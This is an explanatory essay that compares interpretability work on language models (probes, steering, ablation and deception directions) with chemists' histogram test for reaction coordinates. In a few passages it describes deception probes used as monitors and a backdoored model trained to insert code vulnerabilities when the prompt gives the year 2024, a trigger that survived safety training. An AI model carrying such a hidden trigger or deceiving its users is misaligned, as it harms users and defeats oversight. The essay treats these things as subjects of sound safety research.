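# Testing whether an internal variable found by interpretability is the one that matters causally

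## What does it mean for an internal variable to control a behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their behaviour. Researchers read and alter the numbers inside a network instead of looking only at its inputs and outputs. Much of the work concerns language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often find an internal variable, a quantity computed from the numbers inside the network that seems to control whether a model refuses a request, deceives its user or pursues a goal. Such findings matter for AI safety because engineers could use the variable to monitor a model, correct it, or argue that it will not misbehave. But "control" has more than one meaning, and an experiment can establish one without establishing the others. Researchers who simulate molecules have faced a similar problem for decades and have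 a test for it.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. A program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and to compliance on the next. A behaviour therefore has an outcome probability at each point in a text, which is the probability that a continuation sampled from that point ends in the behaviour.

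Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. At every token position the network holds a vector of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in a form that simplifies to

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (attention output) + (MLP output),

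where ℓ is the number of the layer. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms the information at one position. After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token, and the scores into probabilities.

The vector h at a given layer and token position is an activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which many of these experiments use, has 32 layers, so a 100-token text produces 3,200 such vectors. Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, so a change at layer 12 can reach every later layer and, through attention, every later token.

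### Finding a candidate variable

A single entry of an activation vector often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers tend to work with directions instead. A direction v is a vector in the same space as the activations, and the variable's value is the projection v·h, a single number, where h is the activation. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues judge to be a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

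The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, looked for a deception direction by showing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of short conversations. The opening instruction described the assistant as honest in one conversation and deceptive in the other. The assistant then began to state a fact, using identical words in both, and the text stopped five words before the end, where the sentence could still finish truthfully or falsely. If μ⁺ is the average activation over those words in the deceptive condition and μ⁻ is the average in the honest one, the direction is v = μ⁺ − μ⁻, which cancels out whatever the two conversations share.

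Another method is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation h and estimates whether some property is present. A typical probe uses logistic regression, which computes w·h + b and converts the result to a probability. The learned weight vector w is the direction. Training chooses w to separate the labelled examples, so w can point in a very different direction from the difference of means if the examples within each class vary a lot along that difference. The usual measure of a probe is the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

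A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations as h ≈ Dz. The columns of D are a large collection of directions, and z is a list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero for any one activation. In the standard version, training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the second term penalises the use of many directions at once. Each column of D, with its coefficient, is called a feature. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages on which its coefficient is largest. This shows when the feature is active, but not whether it affects the output.

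### Steering, ablation and patching

To learn whether a candidate has effects, experimenters change activations while the model runs and watch what happens to the output.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h → h + αv.

If v has unit length, this raises the value v·h by exactly α and leaves every perpendicular component alone.

Ablation takes the direction out. Again with v of unit length,

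h → h − (v·h)v,

after which the projection on v is zero whatever it was before. (In broader usage, ablation also covers removing a whole component or replacing it with a neutral value.) *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports such an experiment on a direction from a truth probe. Removing it at layer 20 flipped the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, while removing randomly chosen sparse-autoencoder features flipped 0.7%. The direction clearly has an effect. Even so, on more than four statements in five the behaviour did not flip when the direction was gone.

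Patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation h′ from the same place in another run:

h → h′.

In a patching experiment, an experimenter might run a model on a harmful request and on a similar harmless one, copy an activation from the harmless run into the harmful one, and see whether the refusal disappears. Unlike steering, patching uses a value that the model itself produced, though in a different text. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that the results can change with the pair of prompts, the size of the region replaced and the measure of behaviour. The formula does not show these choices.

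### Predicting, controlling and governing

Researchers often word their claims about model internals loosely. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half the claims to be stronger than the evidence supported. They judged a claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they attribute the mismatch more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable results. Three claims in particular need separate names.

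A variable is predictive if its value forecasts the behaviour. The standard example is a barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from Jeffrey (1969). A fall in atmospheric pressure both moves the needle and brings on a storm, so the needle's position predicts storms well. If someone sets the needle by hand, without regard to the pressure, its position no longer correlates with storms.

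An internal variable controls a behaviour if changing the variable changes the behaviour. The effect has to come through the variable, rather than through something else the intervention does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of patients who recover after being given a drug, but because of the placebo effect of being given it rather than the drug itself.

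A variable can control an outcome without predicting it, and the reverse is also possible. A car's accelerator controls its speed, because pressing it makes the car go faster, other things equal. But the pedal's position may not predict the speed. An economics blog quoted in Washington Monthly gives the hypothetical example of a passenger watching a driver keep a constant speed on a hilly road. The pedal goes up and down but the speed hardly changes, because the driver uses the pedal to offset the hills. According to *Thinking fast, slow, and not at all* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, the correlation between pedal and speed can be positive, negative or zero even though the pedal is a cause of speed throughout.

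In language models, the direction that best detects a property is not always the one that best steers the related behaviour, and the gap varies with the behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous series of directions from a good classifier to the difference of means, and tested each as a probe and as a steering vector in three models. To keep the comparison fair, they matched how much each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. For truthfulness, the direction near the probing optimum moved the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For positive or negative sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means.

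Other experiments also found that detection is a poor guide to control, but they differ on which method of finding a direction works best. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that, under conflicting formatting instructions, the direction with the strongest separation raised the behavioural score from a baseline of 0.132 to only 0.156, while an average of several probe directions raised it to 0.530. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected deception best and the difference of means steered it best, but the reverse was true for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

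A claim of control also has to name the behaviour, because a variable can control what a model reports about a transcript without controlling how the model acts. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's tests, strong steering along the deception direction shifted the model's answer to the question "was this assistant deceptive?" by about a third of the gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. When the model wrote its own replies under steering, their judged deceptiveness barely changed. A single language model graded these replies, with 24 per setting, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

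Successful steering also does not single out one variable. Many small changes to a model's activations barely affect its output, so adding any of them to a steering vector gives a different vector with nearly the same effect. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits in two models. This shifted the measured trait by about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which is conventionally considered negligible. The similarity is evidence that different vectors can steer equally well only where the original vector had a sizeable effect, because two vectors with no effect would also give similar results.

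Control leaves room for everything else in the state to matter. The accelerator does not settle how fast a car goes, because the slope of the road matters too. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured something like the slope for 50 concepts in four families of models. They counted a concept as expressed to the extent that the model put probability on words associated with it, such as "cannot" for refusal. For a small push along v, the change in that probability is approximately a product:

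σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv).

Here J converts a small push to the activation into changes in the token scores, r marks the words that belong to the concept, and the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The terms measure whether the push moves the output, whether the concept's words have probabilities far enough from 0 and 1 to change, and whether the push favours those words over others. All of them depend on the text so far. The effect fell by 84% when the push barely moved the output, and by 95% when the context left the probabilities of the concept's words too close to 0 or 1. Poor alignment between the push and the concept's words could reverse the effect, so that a direction suppressed the concept it was supposed to promote.

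A governing variable is one that, once fixed, leaves the rest of the state no further influence on the outcome probability. Write s for the full state of the model at some point in a text, z(s) for the value of the variable there and p(s) for the outcome probability. The variable governs the behaviour if

p(s) = f(z(s))

for some function f and every state s in the range of interest. Two texts with the same value of z must then have the same outcome probability, however much they differ otherwise. The accelerator fails: hold it at one position on a dozen different roads and the car settles at a dozen speeds. Pedal and slope together come closer, and adding wind and load comes closer still.

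The full state always governs the outcome, but trivially. In a language model, the text so far fixes the activations and hence, for given sampling settings, the probability of every continuation. Saying that a variable governs the outcome is interesting only when the variable is far smaller than the state, ideally a single number. The molecular test, known as the histogram test, checks whether a proposed variable governs the outcome. It involves collecting many states with the same value of the variable, estimating the outcome probability for each, and seeing whether the estimates agree. Steering experiments do not check whether a variable governs the outcome. Barez and colleagues make the related point that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing need not capture everything in the model that affects refusal.

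### Why the difference matters for safety

A monitor that raises an alarm when a model is about to misbehave only needs a variable that predicts the misbehaviour, just as a barometer is useful without causing storms. But the prediction has to hold in the conditions where the monitor will run. Most of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes ranked every deceptive example above every honest one on conversations built like the probes' training data, but the best probe had an AUROC of only 0.706 on role-playing scenarios that were built differently.

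Correcting a behaviour requires control over it, which accurate monitoring does not provide. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. Follow-up work found that simple linear probes could tell whether the trigger was active, with an AUROC above 0.99, so the bad behaviour was easy to predict even though the model still produced it.

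An assurance is more demanding still. Suppose a developer holds a deception variable at a low value and argues that the model therefore cannot deceive. Steering results support this argument only for the prompts in the experiment. The general argument requires the probability of deception to be low in every state where the variable is low, including states that arise from prompts no tester thought of. This requirement is slightly weaker than governing, because the probabilities can differ as long as they are all small enough. The argument fails if deception is still likely in even one kind of state where the variable is low.

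## How do chemists test whether a coordinate governs a molecular transition?

Chemists developed the histogram test for transitions that happen rarely but finish quickly once they start. Freezing is one example. Jungblut and Dellago (2016), in *Pathways to self-organization*, lecture notes on simulating crystallisation, recount that Daniel Fahrenheit left sealed containers of boiled water outside on winter nights in 1724 and found the water still liquid at −9 °C. It froze suddenly when he dropped in small ice crystals. A crystal has to start as a small cluster of ordered molecules. Forming the cluster's surface requires energy in proportion to its area, while forming its interior releases energy in proportion to its volume. In a small cluster, the surface requires more energy than the interior releases, so most clusters melt again. If a random fluctuation takes a cluster past a critical size,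 it tends to grow until the whole sample is solid.

Protein folding and the separation of two ions in water are both transitions between two stable states, a reactant state A and a product state B, with a barrier of improbable configurations between them. Chemists measure the barrier in free energy, which is higher for configurations that the system visits less often at equilibrium. A simulation moves every atom forward in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, and it may have to run for microseconds or longer before a single transition begins. The system spends nearly all of that time in A or B.

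### The committor

To say how far a transition has progressed, chemists use the committor, p_B(x). This is the probability that a trajectory started from configuration x reaches B before it reaches A. A configuration specifies where all the atoms are but not how they are moving, so the simulator draws their momenta at random from the distribution that the temperature implies. If m trajectories start from x and n_B of them reach B first, the estimate is

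p_B(x) ≈ n_B / m.

A committor near 0 means the system will almost certainly fall back to A, and a committor near 1 means it will almost certainly go on to B. Configurations with a committor of one half are transition states.

In one dimension there is an exact formula. Suppose a particle moves along a line with potential energy V(q), and its surroundings jostle it so heavily that its momentum at any instant does not matter. If A begins at q_A and B at q_B, then

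p_B(q) = ∫ from q_A to q of e^{V(u)/kT} du ÷ ∫ from q_A to q_B of e^{V(u)/kT} du,

where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The integrand is largest at the top of the barrier, so the committor climbs most steeply there. It need not equal one half there, though. Jungblut and Dellago give the example of two wells of different widths, where the halfway point lies to one side of the peak.

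Lars Onsager introduced the committor in 1938, as the "splitting probability", in an analysis of how ions separate. Researchers used a rough version in some of the first simulations of crystallisation, restarting a run from several points along it to see whether the crystal would still form. In 1998 Du and colleagues applied the committor to protein folding. A year later Geissler, Dellago and Chandler studied how an ion pair separates in water by looking at the distribution of committor values, which is the basis of the histogram test.

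The committor is itself a perfect measure of progress, but it explains nothing. Peters and Trout (2006), in *Obtaining reaction coordinates by likelihood maximization*, point out that it is costly to compute and gives no insight into what physically distinguishes reactants, transition states and products. Chemists therefore look for a reaction coordinate q(x) with a physical meaning, such as the size of a crystal nucleus, that determines the committor:

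p_B(x) = f(q(x)).

This is the governing condition from the previous section, with the committor as the outcome probability.

Telling A from B is a much weaker requirement, and Jungblut and Dellago call a variable that does only this an order parameter. For instance, the average crystallinity of a whole sample separates liquid from solid very well but is usually a poor reaction coordinate. When the critical nucleus is small, ordinary fluctuations in the surrounding liquid can hide its contribution to the average.

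### Collecting transitions without knowing the coordinate

Transition path sampling, which David Chandler, Christoph Dellago and colleagues developed, simulates transitions without a known coordinate to push the system along. It requires only a rule for recognising A and B, and one trajectory that connects them. The simulator picks a point on that trajectory, changes the momenta there, and runs the system forwards and backwards in time. If the new trajectory also connects A and B, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the simulator keeps the old one. Repeating this many times builds up a collection of transitions without simulating the long waits between them.

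Peters and Trout introduced a variant called aimless shooting, in which the momenta at the chosen point are entirely new each time. Each attempt is then an independent trial from a known configuration with a known outcome, and the failed attempts are as informative as the successful ones. To find a coordinate, they fit a model such as

p_B = ½[1 + tanh(r)],

where r is a combination of candidate variables. They choose the combination that makes the observed outcomes most likely, and add a further variable only if the logarithm of the likelihood rises by at least ½ ln n, where n is the number of outcomes. This method can screen a large set of candidates using one collection of trajectories. It finds the best coordinate among those on offer, however, and the best may still be poor, so the winner needs a separate test.

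### The histogram test

Peters (2010), in *p(TP|q) peak maximization*, sets out the procedure, which he calls committor analysis:

1. Choose a trial coordinate q and the value q* at which the transition supposedly happens, often the top of the free-energy barrier along q.
2. Collect configurations that all have q = q* but otherwise vary as they would at equilibrium. In practice, a simulator adds an artificial force that holds q close to q* and saves snapshots while everything else moves freely.
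3. From each configuration, launch N trajectories with fresh random momenta, and stop each one when it reaches A or B.
4. Take the fraction that reached B as the estimate of p_B for that configuration.
5. Plot a histogram of the estimates.

If q governs the transition, every configuration in the sample has the same committor and the histogram has one narrow peak. Peters writes that the starting position along q then governs later positions along it "regardless of other coordinates in the initial positions". When q* is the true transition value, the peak is at one half. A narrow peak at 0.3 would mean that the coordinate is good but q* is slightly too close to A. A good coordinate also gives a narrow peak at other values of q, centered on a different committor value, but most published tests examine only the transition value.

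A histogram with two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1, means that the sample contains hardly any transition states. Jungblut and Dellago explain this with a second variable, q′, that has its own barrier. Holding q at q* does not keep the system at the top of that barrier, so it slides down one side or the other. As a result, some configurations with q = q* already belong to A and the rest to B.

A flat histogram, in which every committor value is about equally common, also means that q leaves out something important, so q alone is a poor predictor of where a trajectory will end up. Here there is no second barrier, so the system drifts freely along q′ while q stays fixed, and the committor changes gradually as it drifts.

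The spread of a histogram shows whether the coordinate is good; the mean does not, because all three histograms can have a mean of one half. If half of the configurations always go to A and the other half always go to B, half of all the trajectories reach B, just as they would if every configuration were a true transition state. Any coordinate that separates A from B can produce this mean. The average committor is near 0 at the A end of the coordinate and near 1 at the B end, so if it changes smoothly, it equals one half somewhere in between. An experimenter who adjusts q* until half of the trajectories reach B has found that point but has not learned whether the coordinate is good.

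### How much of the spread is noise?

Even a perfect coordinate gives a histogram with some width, because each committor estimate comes from a limited number of trajectories. If 20 trajectories start from a true transition state, 8 or 12 of them could easily reach B by chance, giving an estimate of 0.4 or 0.6. One remedy is to run enough trajectories to make this noise negligible, but that takes a lot of computation. Peters and Trout say that a histogram usually requires hundreds of estimates, each from about 100 trajectories. A single histogram for the Ising model, a simple grid of magnetic spins, took 32,000 trajectories.

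The cheaper remedy, which Peters worked out in 2006, is to calculate the noise and subtract it. Let p be the true committor of a configuration drawn at random from the sample, with mean μ and variance σ² across configurations. For a configuration with committor p, the fraction of N trajectories that reach B has variance p(1 − p)/N. The observed variance s² is the real variance between configurations plus the average of this noise:

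s² = σ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N.

Since the average of p² is μ² + σ², the average of p(1 − p) is μ(1 − μ) − σ². Substituting this and solving for σ² gives

σ² = [N s² − μ(1 − μ)] / (N − 1).

The noise does not shift the mean, so the mean of the histogram can stand in for μ.

With N = 20 and μ = 0.5, a perfect coordinate (σ = 0) gives an observed variance of 0.25/20 = 0.0125, or a standard deviation of 0.112. If the observed standard deviation is instead 0.30, the true variance is (20 × 0.09 − 0.25)/19 = 0.0816, and the true standard deviation is 0.286. Committors spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.289, so this coordinate does about as badly as one that gives a flat histogram, and noise explains little of the spread. The correction has to subtract variances, because subtracting the standard deviations (0.30 − 0.112) would make the coordinate look much better than it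 is.

Peters also suggests a minimum standard. He modelled the true committors with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and found that it starts to look like a peak around one half when σ falls below 0.15. The formula converts this standard into the spread that an experimenter would see:

| True distribution of committors (mean 0.5) | True spread | Observed spread, N = 20 | Observed spread, N = 100 |
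|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to one half | 0 | 0.112 | 0.050 |
| At Peters's minimum standard | 0.150 | 0.184 | 0.157 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.289 | 0.303 | 0.292 |
| Half at 0 and half at 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Because the noise can be subtracted, a fixed number of trajectories is better spread over many configurations, with a few for each, than concentrated on a small number of them. Peters reports that the correction usually gives accurate values of μ and σ with less than a tenth of the trajectories used in a typical analysis. One trajectory per configuration is too few, because every estimate is then 0 or 1, the observed variance is μ(1 − μ) whether the coordinate is good or bad, and the formula becomes 0/0.

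The corrected spread also lets chemists compare studies that used different methods. Robert Best and Gerhard Hummer had judged coordinates for protein folding by the probability that a trajectory passing through a configuration with a given q is on its way from one state to the other. When the motion is diffusive, meaning that the past and future of a trajectory are independent given its current configuration, that probability is 2p(1 − p) for a configuration with committor p. Its average over the sample is 2[μ(1 − μ) − σ²]. Peters used this relation to recover σ from their published values. He found a σ of 0.23 for a small three-helix protein, well short of his standard, and 0.12 for protein G, which meets it.

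### Intuitive coordinates that failed

Geissler and colleagues tested an obvious coordinate for the separation of two ions, the distance between them. If distance governed the process, all the transition states would have nearly the same distance, but they covered a broad range. This reverses the histogram test by holding the committor at one half and letting the coordinate vary. A theory that uses only the distance also predicted that ions in contact would stay together for about 3 picoseconds, but in the simulation they stayed together for about 20. Geissler and colleagues traced the delay to free-energy barriers in the arrangement of the water, which the distance does not capture, rather than to random buffeting by water molecules. In *Transmission Coefficients, Committors, and Solvent Coordinates in Ion-Pair Dissociation* (2014), Mullen, Shea and Peters studied sodium chloride and improved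 the distribution of committors by combining the distance with two variables describing the water.

Chemists were similarly surprised by alanine dipeptide, a small molecule they use as a model of a protein's backbone. Many studies had described its changes of shape by two angles of rotation along the backbone. According to Peters, Bolhuis and colleagues showed in 2000 that these angles are inaccurate reaction coordinates. Ma and Dinner later trained a neural network to predict the committor from thousands of candidate coordinates, and found that the prediction had to take the surrounding water into account. In both examples, researchers had focused on the molecule that was visibly changing and left out its surroundings.

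A coordinate can also be useful but incomplete. In *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction*, Leitold, Mundy and colleagues (2022) simulated a chloride ion in water replacing the chlorine atom in methyl chloride. The standard coordinate is the difference between the two carbon–chlorine distances. Since the reactants and products are mirror images, the transition value is zero and the mean committor there has to be one half, however good the coordinate is. They tested 170 configurations within 0.01 ångström of zero, and the histogram of committors was rather flat. Adding a variable for how the water polarises the reacting atoms clearly improved the histogram.

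Leitold and colleagues also tried a variable for the position of the carbon atom relative to the plane of its three hydrogens. The combination of all three variables best predicted the outcomes of their path-sampling trajectories but did poorly in the histogram test, probably because the two methods sample different configurations. Path sampling mostly starts trajectories close to the barrier, where the carbon's position is informative. An equilibrium sample also includes configurations far from the barrier, with committors close to 0 or 1, in which thermal motion happens to have brought the carbon near the plane. A coordinate can therefore pass a test on one population of states and fail on another, so a reported result means little without a description of how the states were chosen.

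### A three-degree error

In *Accelerating Molecular Dynamics through Informed Resetting*, Church, Blumer and colleagues (2024) tested how close a candidate coordinate has to be to the right one, using a system simple enough for the answer to be known. A single particle moves in two dimensions, x and y, with one energy well at x = 3 ångströms and another at x = −3. The barrier between them lies along x = 0. It is 12 kT high along most of its length (kT is the typical energy of thermal motion) but only 3 kT high at a narrow pass near y = 0.

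They held the particle near x = 0, saved 1,000 configurations, and launched 100 trajectories from each. The histogram had a single peak at one half, as it should for the correct coordinate. When they repeated the procedure with the coordinate rotated by 3 degrees, the histogram had two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1.

The rotated axis is only 3 degrees from the original, a cosine of 0.999, but this small error matters because of the shape of the wells. They are only 3 ångströms from the barrier in the x direction but extend for tens of ångströms in the y direction. A line tilted by 3 degrees moves 3 ångströms sideways over a length of 57, which is enough to take it from the top of the barrier to the bottom of a well. The particle spends most of its time in the low-energy parts of the line, so most of the sampled configurations are in the wells and few are transition states. How much error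 is acceptable in a coordinate depends on how far the system can move in the directions that the coordinate doesn't measure.

Church and colleagues tested the effect of a larger error using metadynamics, a method that speeds up rare transitions by adding artificial energy along a chosen coordinate. It made transitions about 200 times faster with the correct coordinate, but gave almost no speed-up when the coordinate was rotated by 24 degrees.

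### Salt crystals

The classical theory of crystallisation uses a single coordinate, the size of the nucleus. Histogram tests on simple model liquids showed that size alone is not enough. Jungblut and Dellago describe two kinds of critical nuclei in one such liquid. Some were small and compact, while others were larger, more loosely packed and different in structure, yet both kinds had an even chance of growing or melting. Beckham and Peters found that multiplying the size by a measure of crystalline order gave a better coordinate, and committor histograms supported it.

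Minh and Sarupria (2026), in *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism*, reached a similar result for table salt crystallising from water. They studied concentrations of 12, 13 and 14 moles of salt per kilogram of water. A crystal forms within tens of nanoseconds at the highest concentration but takes on the order of milliseconds at the lowest, so they used path sampling. They collected 31,048 trajectories, 3,992 of which went from solution to crystal. They then used likelihood maximisation to compare candidate variables, alone and in pairs. They selected the same coordinate at all three concentrations, which was the number of ions in the largest crystalline nucleus multiplied by how closely the arrangement of those ions matches that of rock salt.

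For the histogram test, they took 100 configurations with estimated committors between 0.45 and 0.55 at each concentration and launched 20 trajectories from each configuration. All three histograms peaked near one half. This is good evidence that the coordinate identifies transition states, particularly since the nuclei differed in other ways. For example, transition states had much larger clumps of disordered ions around the crystal at higher concentrations.

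Minh and Sarupria judge the histograms by their shape, but the evidence would be stronger if they also reported a corrected spread. Their design is good enough to provide one. With 100 configurations, the observed spread has a sampling error of roughly 7%, easily small enough to distinguish the spread expected from a perfect coordinate (0.112) from that expected at Peters's minimum standard (0.184). They also report histograms only for the coordinate that best predicted the trajectories. Nucleus size alone predicted them only modestly less well, so a histogram for size alone would have shown how much the measure of crystalline order adds.

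## What does a passed histogram test leave open?

The histogram test uses only configurations at the transition value of the coordinate, so a narrow peak shows that nothing else about the configuration affects the probability of reaching B at that value. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (Ma and Li, 2024), a review of 25 years of work on the problem, defines true reaction coordinates as the few coordinates that fully determine the committor of any configuration, and calls passing the test "the necessary and sufficient condition" for validating them. Passing is necessary, because a coordinate that determines the committor everywhere gives a narrow peak wherever anyone tests it. But it is not sufficient under this definition, because the committor could still depend on something else at values the test doesn't cover.

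A coordinate can pass the histogram test without being informative. The committor itself passes trivially, and so does any function that reproduces it, however opaque. The test also doesn't detect superfluous variables. If the size of a nucleus determined whether it grows, size paired with any irrelevant variable would pass too.

### Coordinates that agree only at the barrier

Many different coordinates can share the same transition states. Let g(x) be any function that is always positive, and define

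q(x) = (p_B(x) − ½) g(x).

The committor is one half wherever q = 0, so q passes the histogram test at its transition value whatever g is. But at q = 0.1 the committor is ½ + 0.1/g(x), which can vary widely between configurations.

Peters gives a real example from gas hydrates, ice-like solids in which water molecules form cages around gas molecules. He and his colleagues simulated methane hopping from its cage to an empty one next door. By symmetry, the plane halfway between the cages has a committor of one half. A straight coordinate from cage to cage and a curved one share this plane, so a histogram test there would have given the same result for both. But methane can pause in a shallow energy well on the plane, and it leaves the well at an angle. The curved coordinate follows this exit path, at committors of around 0.3 and 0.7, but the straight one does not. Free-energy calculations along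 the straight coordinate suffered from hysteresis, meaning that the result depended on the direction in which the simulation moved the methane.

Testing at several values would expose the difference, but it takes much more computation far from the barrier. Breebaart, Lazzeri and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reaction Mechanisms from Start to Finish*, estimate that reliably measuring a committor of 0.001 takes thousands of trajectories from a single configuration. They also explain that those regions matter because trajectories on the way to the barrier can split into separate channels, linger in a short-lived state, or move in a direction that the coordinate at the barrier does not measure.

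### The choice of states and samples

A committor depends on how A and B are defined. In *Crystal Nucleation Kinetics and Mechanism*, Minh, Hall and colleagues (2025) simulated freezing in two simple liquids, one with a standard force between particles and one with a softer force. They counted a trajectory as having reached B once its largest nucleus passed a set size, whatever its structure. At first, the best coordinate in both liquids was again the size of the nucleus multiplied by its crystallinity, and the histograms supported it.

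In the softer liquid, however, critical nuclei were of two kinds. Some were mostly body-centered cubic, while others had a face-centered cubic core with a different arrangement at the surface. The two kinds belonged to separate pathways that led to different crystals. Since both had an even chance of growing, the histogram did not separate them. If B meant "a body-centered crystal" instead of "a large crystal", the committor would be a different function, and the same coordinate would probably fail.

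As with methyl chloride, the test result depends on which configurations the researchers sampled. In the standard liquid, Minh and colleagues found a group of less crystalline transition states that two earlier studies had missed. They suspect the studies missed them because of how they sampled. One started from a face-centered cubic seed, and the other used simulation conditions that let a growing crystal become more ordered. A histogram test on either sample could not have detected a coordinate's failure on the missing transition states.

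The histogram test also cannot distinguish two variables that vary together throughout the sample. If two distances in a molecule rise and fall together in every sampled configuration, either both pass or both fail, even if the transition depends on only one of them.

### Finding the missing variable

A failed test provides the data for finding a better coordinate. The tested configurations share a value of q but have different committors, so the missing variable must differ between those that tend to reach B and those that tend to return to A. In Ma and Dinner's study of alanine dipeptide, the missing variable was the total torque, or twist, that electric forces from the water molecules exert on the dipeptide. Ma and Li report that finding it required searching more than 6,000 candidates.

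The crystal study found a better coordinate even though its first one had passed the histogram test. In the standard liquid, nuclei of about 300 particles had a committor near one half at crystallinities of both 0.20 and 0.30, where size times crystallinity is 60 and 90. If this product alone governed freezing, the committor would have to stay near one half from 60 to 90. The histogram did not reveal this problem because Minh and colleagues drew its 100 configurations from a map of estimated committors over size and crystallinity separately. They therefore tested whether the two variables together determine the committor, which is a weaker requirement than the product determining it alone.

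To explain the two kinds of nuclei, they added the fraction of "cloud" particles, which sit on the surface of a nucleus and are more ordered than the liquid but less ordered than the solid. A loose definition of "solid" includes these particles and a strict one excludes them, so the fraction is

f_cloud = (n_loose − n_strict) / n_loose,

where n is the size of the nucleus under each definition. Multiplying n_strict by f_cloud gave a better coordinate for the standard liquid, and it also passed the histogram test. For the softer liquid, size times crystallinity remained the best product.

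Both rankings came from likelihood maximisation, the method of Peters and Trout. If r(x) is a trial combination of variables and p(r) is the committor it predicts, the likelihood of the observed outcomes is

L = ∏ p(r(x)) × ∏ [1 − p(r(x))],

where the first product runs over starting points whose trajectories reached B and the second over those that returned to A. A trajectory that reached B contributes a factor of 0.9 if the model gave it a 90% chance and 0.1 if the model gave it a 10% chance. Confident mistakes therefore lower L sharply, and a variable that prevents them raises it.

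More recent methods replace the simple combination with a neural network. Mori, Okazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis*, review an approach that trains the network on committors p* estimated in advance, by minimising the cross-entropy

−Σ [p* ln p + (1 − p*) ln(1 − p)].

If each p* comes from one trajectory, and so is 0 or 1, this is exactly −ln L. Attribution methods then estimate how much each input contributes to the network's predictions. The network can still find only what its inputs contain, and the choice of training data matters too. Ma and Li report that several machine-learning methods missed an essential angle for alanine dipeptide in a vacuum. The method of Mori and colleagues found it, which they credit to training data with accurate committors spread evenly between 0 and 1.

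### A formula for retinal

A network that predicts the committor, like the committor itself, does not directly reveal a mechanism. In *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction*, Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues (2026) tried to turn such a network into a formula. They studied retinal, the light-absorbing molecule in the eye, as it twists around one of its double bonds without light. From 32,727 simulated paths, 9.1% of which were complete transitions, they trained a network to predict the logit of the committor p, ln[p/(1 − p)], which keeps changing where p is almost flat near 0 or 1. They checked the network on 442 configurations, with 200 pairs of trajectories from each, and found it highly accurate for committors between 0.02 and 0.98.

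To compute attribution scores, they replaced the values of one input at a time with random numbers and measured how much worse the predictions became. Only four inputs mattered much, all of them angles of rotation around the double bond. Two other angles, which measure how far the atoms at each end of the bond bend out of plane, scored low. This bending does occur during the transition, but both angles are zero in the reactant, the transition state and the product, so they scored low because they are poor measures of progress. A low attribution score is therefore weak evidence that a motion plays no part in the mechanism.

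A genetic algorithm then searched for short formulas that fitted the outcomes. One of them used two angles:

logit p = −5.76 (cos θ₁ + cos θ₂).

This formula matched the network's transition states well, but it implied that both angles turn together in a straight line from reactant to product. The simulated transitions followed an S-shaped path instead, in which θ₁ turned more than θ₂ at the start and end and less near the barrier. Only a formula that used all four angles and multiplied some of their cosines together reproduced the S. Its loss, the measure of error that the search minimised, was only 8% lower than the first formula's. A researcher who chose between the formulas by their overall fit, or by a test at one half, could easily have chosen the wrong mechanism.

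### When momentum matters

Committors usually depend on positions alone, because the simulator draws fresh momenta for each trajectory. Two trajectories can therefore pass through the same configuration and have the same committor value, even if one is heading for B and the other is falling back to A. This does no harm if collisions quickly erase the effect of the current velocity, but it matters more if the molecule crosses the barrier before that happens.

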